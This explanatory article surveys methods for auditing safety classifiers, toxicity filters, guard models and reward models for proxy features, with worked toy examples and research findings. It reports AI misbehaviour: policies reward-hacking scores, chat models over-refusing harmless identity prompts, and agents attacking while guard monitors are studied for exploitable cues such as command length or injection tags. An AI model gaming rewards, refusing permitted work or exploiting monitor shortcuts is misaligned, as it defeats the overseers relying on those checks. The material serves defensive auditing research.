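# Using interpretability tools to audit safety classifiers and reward models for proxy features

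## What these models judge and how auditors look for proxy features

Many AI products contain a second model that only judges text. Some of these models classify messages as safe or unsafe, and others score the quality of answers. Developers train them on examples that people or other models have already labeled, and training strengthens whatever patterns predict the labels, which can lead to errors. For example, a toxicity filter can learn to react to the name of a minority group because the name often appeared in abusive comments, and a model that scores answers can learn to favor bulleted lists because good answers often had them. A proxy feature is a property that the model uses in its decision and that correlates with the intended target in the training data, but is not the target itself.

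An auditor can look for proxy features by editing a text and seeing how the model's output changes, or by reading and altering the model's activations (the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next). The second approach is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute.

### Harm classifiers, refusals and reward models

A harm classifier takes in text and returns a label or a probability of harm. The current form is the guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts, responses or agent actions as safe or unsafe. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) traces the usual design to Llama Guard, a language model that reads a list of hazard categories and the conversation, then writes a verdict and the categories violated. Guard models like this have between 1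 and 9 billion parameters. Some check only the user's request. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads the request before the chat model does and returns a safe or unsafe verdict with a policy category. The training sets are large. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard models on 1.19 million labeled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026). Nobody can inspect by hand everything that happens to separate the safe items from the unsafe ones in a set of that size.

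A chat model also makes a safety judgment when it declines a request. The characteristic error in this judgment is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. The same network makes the decision and writes the answer, so an auditor has no separate classifier to test and works with the refusals and the activations instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes one approach, in which Arditi and colleagues searched across layers and token positions for the direction in activation space that best steers a model towards or away from refusing.

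A reward model gives a response a numerical score meant to predict human preference. Developers use the scores to train or select the outputs of another language model, the policy. The training data consist of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

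*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers attach a small linear layer, the reward head, to a language model's final hidden state and train the whole model to minimize −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Here r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

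The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score means nothing until it is compared with a rival answer's score. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes reward models awkward for standard explanation methods, which usually need an output that is meaningful on its own.

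### How a scoring error becomes a training target

A toy reward model might give 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points for each bullet point. A wrong answer with five bullets would then score 2.5, while a correct answer in plain prose would score 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that half-point lead corresponds to a 62% predicted chance that a person would prefer the wrong answer.

This flaw matters more because the scores are used in training, not just in reports. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, and reinforcement learning. In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy has no access to what the human graders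 had in mind. In the toy model, four bullets raise the score as much as being right does, and there is no limit on the number of bullets. Bullets are also far easier to produce than correct answers. The score then rises while performance on the real goal gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

Selection has the same weakness, even without any training. In best-of-N, a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a policy answers correctly 60% of the time and independently uses five bullets half the time. With N = 2, a reward model that tracked only correctness would select a correct answer 84% of the time. The toy model does so only 72% of the time, because it scores a wrong answer with bullets above a right one without them.

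The true quality of each answer is known in the toy case but mostly unknown for real models. Researchers who study over-optimization often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This makes experiments affordable, but a gold model can have proxy features too.

### When a used feature is a mistake

A correlation is not enough to establish that a feature is a proxy. The field has no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a usable one, which splits a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the correct output that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. A model that relies on the spurious part will therefore perform well in development and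 badly in deployment.

Such correlations come either from the world itself or from how the data was collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background predicts the label outside the dataset too. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures predicts the label because of how someone collected the photographs. Either can become a shortcut, since ordinary training gives the model images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

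The toy model's weight on bullets could have either origin. Graders may like lists. Training would produce a weight of 0.5 per bullet if, between two equally correct answers, graders picked the version with five bullets 92% of the time (σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92). In that case the reward model predicts its labels perfectly, and any problem is a mismatch between what graders chose and what the developer wanted. Alternatively, graders may not care about lists, and the bulleted answers in the data may have come from a better writer.

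The same feature can be legitimate for a different task. A habitat classifier, for example, should use the background of the photograph and ignore the bird. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes this more exact with two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. The word "not" doesn't determine the sentiment by itself, but ignoring it would lead to many errors, so a good classifier has to use it together with its context. When Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature like this from a model's internal representation, performance dropped significantly.

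Testing whether a model relies too much on a feature it needs is hard, because the tester has to change the rest of the input while keeping the feature fixed. Joshi and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on what the rest of the input contains. They tested a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another on pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model got 56.2% right on a set of such pairs built as a challenge, and 93.6% on similar pairs from the dataset it was trained for. The challenge set contained passive constructions and other grammar that the model had rarely seen, so some of its apparent reliance on shared words was probably just unfamiliarity with the grammar.

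So for the toy model, bullets are a mistake in an answer to an arithmetic question but may be right in an answer to "list the steps." *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of distinction for length. It counts a reward model's length preference as a bias only when verbosity alone leads the model to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

### Prediction, decodability and reliance

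Three claims about a feature are easily confused. The first is that the feature predicts the label. For example, answers with bullet points won more often in the data. The second is that the feature is decodable, meaning that someone can tell from the model's activations whether an answer had bullet points. The third and strongest is the causal claim that the model relies on the feature, meaning that changing the feature while holding the rest fixed changes the model's output.

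A model can encode a feature without relying on it. Suppose the toy model's final hidden state has three numbers. The first, c, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second, b, is the number of bullets. The third, k, is 1 if the question concerns cooking and 0 otherwise. The reward head computes 2c + 0.5b + 0k. An auditor could read the topic from this hidden state with perfect accuracy, but the topic has no effect on the score. Even if cooking answers won more often in the training data, so that the topic also predicted the label, the model would still not rely on it.

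In real networks, the layers where a feature is easiest to read may not be the ones where it affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that belong to the objects with those from another image flipped the answer, although little count information could be read from those parts. In the final layer, the same parts encoded the count clearly, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

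### Counterfactual pairs

The most direct test of reliance is to use the same model to score a counterfactual pair, two texts meant to differ in only one property. Rewriting the correct plain answer as five bullets with the same content raises the toy score from 2.0 to 4.5, so the effect of the bullets is 2.5.

Comparing average scores over existing texts does not give this number. Suppose 80% of the bulleted answers in a collection are correct, but only 40% of the plain ones are. The bulleted answers, with five bullets each, average 4.1 points and the plain ones 0.8, but 0.8 points of that 3.3-point gap come from correctness rather than the bullets.

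Auditors usually ask a language model to do the rewriting, and language models rarely change only one thing. Suppose the model turns a wrong plain answer into a bulleted list and also corrects the mistake. The score rises from 0 to 4.5, and the auditor overestimates the effect of bullets by 2 points. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. It turns the rewritten text back into its original form and compares the scores of the two rewrites. In the toy case, the second rewrite is a plain, correct answer that scores 2.0, so the difference is 2.5, which is the actual effect of bullets.

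Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite on a case where they knew the effect should be about zero. They added typos to film reviews, but only to reviews that began with a vowel, and measured the effect of beginning with a vowel on a reward model's score. Comparing group averages gave a false effect that grew with the number of typos. So did comparing each review with a single rewrite, because the rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected typos without being asked to. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero. Its guarantee assumes that the rewriter makes the same side changes in both directions and that these changes add to the score independently of everything else. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, the rewriter fixed mistakes when adding bullets and put the mistakes back when removing the bullets.

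Because a reward model's scores matter only in comparison, it also matters whether a change in score is large enough to change which answer is preferred. If bullets are added to the wrong answer one at a time, it scores 1.5 with three bullets, still below the plain correct answer, and overtakes the correct answer with five. Jiang and colleagues call an edit that reverses the preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. They collect both because together they show roughly where the preference changes.

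Auditors can use pairs without access to the model's internals, which is a large practical advantage. But pairs only test features the auditor thinks of, so an auditor who doesn't think of bullets won't write a pair that tests for them. A bulleted rewrite also has more line breaks and shorter sentences than the original, so even a clear result leaves some doubt about whether the model reacts to the bullets, the line breaks or the sentence length.

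### Probes and difference-of-means directions

A probe is a simple, usually linear, classifier or direction fitted to a model's internal activations. To build one, an auditor collects texts with and without a property, runs them through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and fits the probe to tell the two groups apart. The difference-of-means version needs no fitting at all. It takes the average activation of the texts with the property, subtracts the average of the texts without it, and scales the result to length 1:

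p = (mean of h₊ − mean of h₋) / ‖mean of h₊ − mean of h₋‖

With content-matched pairs, the toy model's two averages differ only in b, so p points along the bullet coordinate. The auditor now knows that the model represents bullets and where it represents them. But a second probe, for cooking, would be just as accurate, so the auditor can't tell from accuracy which of the two properties moves the score.

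Accuracy can also mislead because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in almost anything. Barez and colleagues describe a standard control, in which the auditor trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. A small difference suggests that the real probe's accuracy comes from its own flexibility. They advise treating probes as a source of hypotheses and testing these by intervention.

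### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds a property that the auditor has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding properties nobody has named yet. It is a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, ĥ, of dictionary directions, with the numbers in z as the weights. Training minimizes

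L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, and it pushes the network to use few of them; λ sets the balance between the two. The result is a dictionary of SAE features, which researchers interpret by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

An SAE applied to the toy model might produce an entry that is active on lists and little else, and an auditor browsing the dictionary could spot it without having suspected bullets beforehand. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features in this way on real reward models, which do show a formatting preference. The entry alone is only a sign that the model represents lists, and its label is a person's or another model's interpretation of some examples.

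The dictionary may also divide concepts differently than the auditor does. Suppose the toy model counts numbered steps as bullets, and the SAE has one entry for dashes and another for numbers. An auditor who finds only the first will underestimate the problem. Barez and colleagues describe a related fault called absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" does not activate on "short" because "short" has its own entry. To measure how common such failures are, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's known examples. Of 1,347 features that scored high for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. An auditor cannot identify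 these features from their labels.

SAE dictionaries are also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. If a dictionary has no "bullet" feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores bullets.

### Ablation and null-space projection

To find out whether the model relies on a feature that can be decoded from it, the auditor has to intervene. Ablation sets a feature or direction to zero inside the model and lets the rest of the computation run. If the auditor zeroes the toy SAE's entry for dashes, a wrong answer with five dashes falls from 2.5 to 0 while the correct plain answer stays at 2.0, which corrects the ranking. But a wrong answer with five numbered steps still scores 2.5 and outranks the correct one.

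Null-space projection does the same job for a probe. It removes from an activation its component along the chosen direction:

h′ = h − (h · p) p

What it removes depends on what the probe learned. In the table below, the middle column uses a direction from content-matched pairs. The last column uses a direction from the unbalanced collection described earlier, where 80% of bulleted answers and 40% of plain ones were correct, so the difference of means partly reflects correctness as well as bullets.

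| Answer | Original score | Matched direction removed | Unbalanced direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| Correct, five bullets | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong, five bullets | 2.5 | 0.0 | −0.78 |

The matched direction repairs the toy model cleanly, but the unbalanced one overcorrects, so the model now penalizes lists by 0.78 points for every five bullets. An auditor who checked only that wrong bulleted answers no longer win would consider both repairs successful.

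Removing a direction may leave the output unchanged because the model doesn't use the property, because it holds a second copy of it elsewhere, or because a later layer recomputes it from the text. Barez and colleagues state explicitly that unchanged performance does not establish that the information is unused.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that align with a probe are also the ones that influence a model's answers. They applied a published truthfulness probe to a 9-billion-parameter chat model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked the model's SAE features twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating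 features that appeared only on the probe list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The study covers one probe on one model, but it suggests that alignment with a probe can be a poor guide to which features are worth removing.

### Five questions for an audit

The toy model is easy to audit because its formula is given. For a real classifier, refusal mechanism or reward model, auditors gather evidence piece by piece, and five questions help them track which pieces they have.

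1. What was found? It matters whether the auditors went looking for a particular property or a search turned it up.
2. Does the model rely on it? Only an intervention answers this, whether on the text or on the activations.
3. Is relying on it a mistake? The answer depends on what the judge is for, and sometimes on the prompt.
4. What repair did anyone try? The options include new training data, a change to the activations and a correction to the final scores.
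5. Did the repair help beyond the test that exposed the fault? The test should include out-of-distribution text, drawn from a different source than the data behind the repair. For a reward model it should also include the answers of a policy optimized against the repaired scores. A repair fitted to dashes passes every test made of dashes, and a policy under pressure to score well can still switch to numbered steps.

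## Toxicity filters that react to identity words

The earliest well-documented proxy features in a safety classifier are words that name social groups. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man." *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) reports that the word "woman" had a similar effect.

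### A skewed training set

Jigsaw's own researchers traced the fault to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). The classifier they examined was trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, which human raters had labeled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the held-out test data, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that flagged all of them would have been right more often than wrong. The word "heterosexual," by contrast, was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

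To repair the filter, Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples of the over-represented words to its training data. They took 4,620 passages containing these words from Wikipedia articles and assumed that the passages were not toxic. (They checked 1,000 and confirmed that 99.5% were not.) Toxic comments also tend to be short, so they balanced the data separately at each length. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages added instead.

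To test whether a model relied on identity words, they put these words into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything," which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Within a template only the identity word varies, so a model that ignored these words would make the same errors for all of them. They subtracted the overall false-positive rate from each word's rate, where the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sentences that the model flags, and added up the sizes of these differences. The repair reduced this total by 29%, while the random passages increased it by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

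That is good evidence for the cause, but most of the disparity remained, and short templates don't look much like real comments. Jigsaw's *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later addressed the second problem by introducing a large test set of online comments that crowd workers had labeled for the groups mentioned.

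Rebalancing the training data can also make a filter flag more harmless comments. Reichert and colleagues used data from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform, where 14.9% of the comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, against 6.8% of the rest. They built a new training set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, both with and without identity references. In their two-layer network, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% for other comments, although the ratio between the groups improved. A likely reason for the increase is that half of the new training examples were toxic, compared with about 8% of the original ones.

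### Counterfactual token fairness

Comparing error rates across groups requires labeled data. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs only the model's scores. The test measures how much a text's score changes when the group it names is replaced with another. The paper's baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

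Let f(x) be the predicted probability that text x is toxic, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by swapping identity words in x for others on a fixed list. The classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness, with tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x).

In practice, Garg and colleagues report the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, which they call the gap. They compared three repairs:

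- **Blindness** replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder.
- **Counterfactual augmentation** adds swapped copies of the training comments, with their original labels.
- **Counterfactual logit pairing** adds a penalty λ|g(x) − g(x′)| to the training loss, where g is the model's raw score, before the sigmoid function.

The models were trained on Wikipedia comments using 35 identity words, with other words held out to test whether the repairs would generalize. The gaps below were measured on short, harmless comments from a different forum.

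| Repair | Gap, training words | Gap, held-out words | Score for "Some people are gay" | Score for "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness guarantees that the gap closes, but partly by making the sentence about straight people look toxic, because the placeholder has picked up the bad associations of the words it replaced. Logit pairing gives both sentences a low score, as a moderator would want. However, it reduced the gap on held-out words by only about a sixth, so most of what the model learned was specific to the list.

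All the models were about equally good at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones overall, so a developer who looked only at that measure would not have noticed the fault, or that repairing it made the filter miss more abuse. Among test comments with identity words, the strongest version of logit pairing got 83 wrong that the baseline had classified correctly, and corrected only 20 of the baseline's errors. The researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, the comment's toxicity depended on which group it named.

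### When a swap is not a fair comparison

Those 27 cases point to a problem with the test itself, because a classifier sometimes needs the identity word, just as it can need "not" in a film review. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

They tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer. But the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, so the model was treating groups alike even where it shouldn't. The network's internal vectors for the identity words may explain why. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.25 in the baseline model and 0.81 with a stronger penalty, again applied only to harmless comments. A network that represents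 "gay" and "straight" almost identically in harmless comments will have trouble telling them apart in abusive ones.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) restricted the swaps instead. It kept a swap only if GPT-2, an early language model, rated the new sentence at least as likely as the original. This filter relies on GPT-2's stereotypes. For example, GPT-2 should assign a lower probability to a sentence about terrorism when the swap names a group that people don't stereotypically connect with terrorism, so the filter drops that swap.

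They applied logit pairing to these swaps in a classifier for posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. On neutral template sentences, the average difference in raw scores fell from 1.99 to 0.87. Pairing all swaps of non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues had tried, left it at 1.98. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts it catches with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, stayed at 73.3 with the filtered swaps, compared with 70.0 when all swaps were paired.

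It's less clear that the filter preserved the distinctions it was meant to. On stereotyped sentences, where scores should be free to differ if the argument for the filter is right, the difference fell from 2.22 to 0.75 with the filter and to 0.76 without it. The paper presents this as an improvement, but it could equally mean that the classifier had become less sensitive to which group a stereotype targets. Annotators shown two possible swaps also agreed with the model about the better one only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

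### Penalizing the explanation

Another approach leaves the text alone and changes how much weight the model puts on identity words during training. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, started with BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, and trained it on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful. They then measured each word's importance with a method called sampling and occlusion:

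φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s is the model's raw score for hate, and the average is over many versions of the sentence in which a language model has rewritten the words near w. Averaging removes the effect of any particular context. Words such as "muslim" and "jews" ranked among the most important for predicting hate.

The repair, known as explanation regularization, adds α Σ φ(w)² to the training loss, summed over whichever of 25 group words appear in the text. This pushes the average effect of a group word towards zero. In principle, the model can still use the word in combination with its neighbors, which it could not do if the developer deleted the word.

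Kennedy and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test from 12,500 New York Times articles containing the same group words, and assumed that none was hateful. A model that never flags anything would score 100% on this test, so the score is only informative alongside F1 on Gab posts. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick later reran the experiments using the original code (*Reproducibility Report*, 2021).

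| Gab classifier | F1, original | News accuracy, original | F1, rerun | News accuracy, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Explanation penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |

In both sets of results, the penalty reduced false alarms on news without hurting detection on Gab, while deleting the words reduced false alarms more but made detection worse. A stronger penalty (α = 1.0) raised news accuracy to 90.1% in the original experiments, with a slightly lower F1 of 66.7. But results varied by several points between training runs, and the rerun did not reproduce the gain in news accuracy with training data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Kennedy and colleagues reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4%, but in the rerun accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%.

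### Sentiment about different groups

All of these repairs start from a list of words. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a classifier uses a broader concept, sentiment, in the same way for every group. The classifier was an open-source model trained on about 1.8 million Civil Comments posts, and its developers had already trained it to reduce identity bias.

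The method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works on the model's activations. For "very positive sentiment," the researchers filled the template "They are ___" with adjectives such as "wonderful," ran the sentences through the model and averaged the activations of 50 of them to get a vector v. Then, for each of 1,000 random tweets, they calculated whether moving its activation r slightly in the direction of v would raise the model's raw score h for a label such as "toxic," which happens when the derivative ∇h(r) · v is positive. The TCAV score is the fraction of tweets with a positive derivative. The researchers repeated this with 100 different vectors for each concept.

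When the subject of a sentence was "they", the model responded sensibly to the adjectives. Its average TCAV score for toxicity was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and zero for neutral and positive ones. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, however, the scores stayed high even with very positive adjectives, so a sentence like "Black people are wonderful" would push the model towards a toxic label. For disabled people, the model didn't respond even to very negative adjectives.

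A TCAV score is more informative than a probe's accuracy because it depends on how the output responds to the concept. It is still weaker evidence than rescoring an edited text, since it is based on the effect of a tiny change in the activations and doesn't measure the size of that effect. The researchers also tested the "they" sentences directly. Adding a very negative sentence to a tweet raised its toxicity probability by 0.22 on average, while adding a positive one had almost no effect. They suggested adding more training examples that praise the over-flagged groups and more that abuse disabled people, but did not try it.

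### Dialect and reclaimed words

A filter can also penalize the way a group writes. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that surface markers of African American English correlate more strongly with hate speech labels than markers of white-aligned English do. Dialect is harder to audit than an identity word because it is spread across spelling, grammar and vocabulary, so an auditor can't test for it by swapping a single word.

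Dialect bias may have a different cause. Even if raters had labeled every comment in Jigsaw's data correctly, the model would still have learned to associate the word "gay" with toxicity, because the mix of comments was skewed. With dialect, some of the labels themselves may be wrong because human moderators' stereotypes carry over into their annotations, and adding more data labeled the same way won't fix that.

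A reclaimed slur can be friendly when a member of the group uses it and abusive when an outsider does. Perspective API receives only the text, so it has to give both uses the same score. Changing the classifier's weights can't solve this without more information about the speaker and the conversation.

### Filters since 2022

Developers have made some models rely less on identity words, but the models still rely on them to some extent, and some of the errors now involve other words or missed abuse. Perspective API still reacted to identity references in 2022. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite harmless comments about Islam, using instructions such as "make this not about Muslims," and had people check the results. Perspective's toxicity score fell by 0.15 on average. When the researchers only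 swapped listed words for Christian equivalents, it fell by 0.08. This may be because the filter treated any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, in which case swapping one religion for another would hide most of the effect. For comments about sexual orientation, the rewrites lowered the score by 0.25, though this figure comes from only 48 pairs.

Other commercial filters had the same fault. In 2024 Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. They swapped words and estimated how much each word contributed to the score, and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate, but missed hate expressed in coded language.

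The size and direction of the errors differed a lot between services. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. Perspective made the opposite error on the full dataset containing those texts, a largely machine-generated collection of implicit hate speech. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. The choice of threshold explains part of this, since Perspective ranked hateful texts above harmless ones fairly well. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

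Chat models show a similar mix of errors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models handle risky and harmless prompts, found that models refused harmless prompts that named prominent identity groups. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." It also found that models were much more vulnerable to attacks aimed at disabled people, whom the classifier in Nejadgholi and colleagues' study also failed to protect.

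For guard models, there is more evidence about missed bias than about false alarms. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), which tested models including Llama Guard 3, concluded that guard models are not good enough to detect social bias on their own. This finding doesn't show whether they also wrongly flag harmless text because it contains identity words.

Perspective's progress is hard to judge because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version histories. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Outsiders can't tell how much of this drop, if any, came from fixing the identity fault. The errors also spread beyond comment sections, since AI developers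 used Perspective to filter language models' training data and grade their outputs. If a filter overrates the toxicity of harmless writing about gay people, less of that writing will remain in the training data.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of operation and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can keep looking for patterns in those scores, but they won't be able to score new counterfactual pairs after the shutdown.

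## Testing guard models for shortcuts

Auditors have a less obvious place to start with guard models than they had with toxicity filters, which flagged harmless sentences that named a minority group. Guard models judge long conversations and the actions of AI agents, and much of their training and test data comes from language models or scripted attacks, which can leave unintended patterns in the data.

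### Three levels of evidence

In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) split the search for shortcuts into three claims and test them in order. They study guard models for AI agents. Each guard takes as input the user's request, the task history and the agent's next tool call, such as sending an email, and predicts whether the call should be blocked. They divide each benchmark record into a cue z, such as the length of a command, and the remaining context s that a guard needs to judge the action.

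1. **Label predictability.** A crude rule that sees only z predicts the benchmark's labels.
2. **Association.** The guard blocks more often when the cue is present. With g = 1 for a block, the measure is the average of g over records with the cue minus its average over records without it.
3. **Paired sensitivity.** Changing only the cue changes the guard's decisions. The measure is the average over records of P(block | edited record) − P(block | original record).

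The third level uses counterfactual pairs, with extra precautions for guards that can give different answers to the same input. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the guard several times on both the original and edited versions, mix the order of those calls, and include a placebo edit that changes only the formatting.

### Cues that predict benchmark labels

Crude rules could partly predict the labels in all three benchmarks examined. LinuxArena contains recordings of agents working in live software environments, some honest and some carrying out an attack. In 576 distinct recordings, the attacks used shorter shell commands on average. Ranking the recordings by command length alone, shortest first, put a random attack above a random honest recording 91% of the time. This may reflect how the developers collected the data, because in one part of the sample people wrote the attacks and a model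 produced the honest recordings.

AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps from tests in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The test software wraps the planted text in INFORMATION tags. All 352 unsafe steps contain the tags, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags a step if it contains the tags and the tool's name starts with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete," catches 97% of the unsafe steps, with an F1 score of 0.80.

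A table that only records whether each tool was usually safe or unsafe in the training data does even better, with an F1 of 0.90. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested it on a domain left out of that data, F1 fell to 0.50, because only 17% of the steps used a tool listed in the table.

In AgentHarm-Traj, 72% of the 731 steps are unsafe, so a rule that flags every step has an F1 of 0.84. The F1 of TS-Guard, an open guard model built to judge tool calls, fell from 0.90 to 0.72 when every interaction counted equally instead of every step, because harmful interactions contributed an average of 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7. The same change raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe steps, from 0.75 to 0.78.

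Some of these cues clearly don't explain the guards' decisions. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 had scored some of the LinuxArena recordings. Among recordings with similar command lengths, its scores ranked attacks above honest recordings 90% of the time, while ranking by length alone did so 61% of the time, so its scores did not depend on length alone. In AgentHarm-Traj, the researchers found 16 groups of steps where the same tool call with the same arguments appeared in both safe and unsafe contexts. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.92 in the unsafe contexts and 0.41 in the safe ones, whereas a guard that used only the tool's name would have scored them the same.

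### When the researchers edited the cues

The INFORMATION tags were a better candidate for a shortcut. All seven guards in the comparison blocked harmless steps more often when the tags were present, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model prompted to act as a guard, did so by far the most. But this may not be a shortcut, because the tags surround text that an attacker may have planted, which gives a guard some reason to be cautious.

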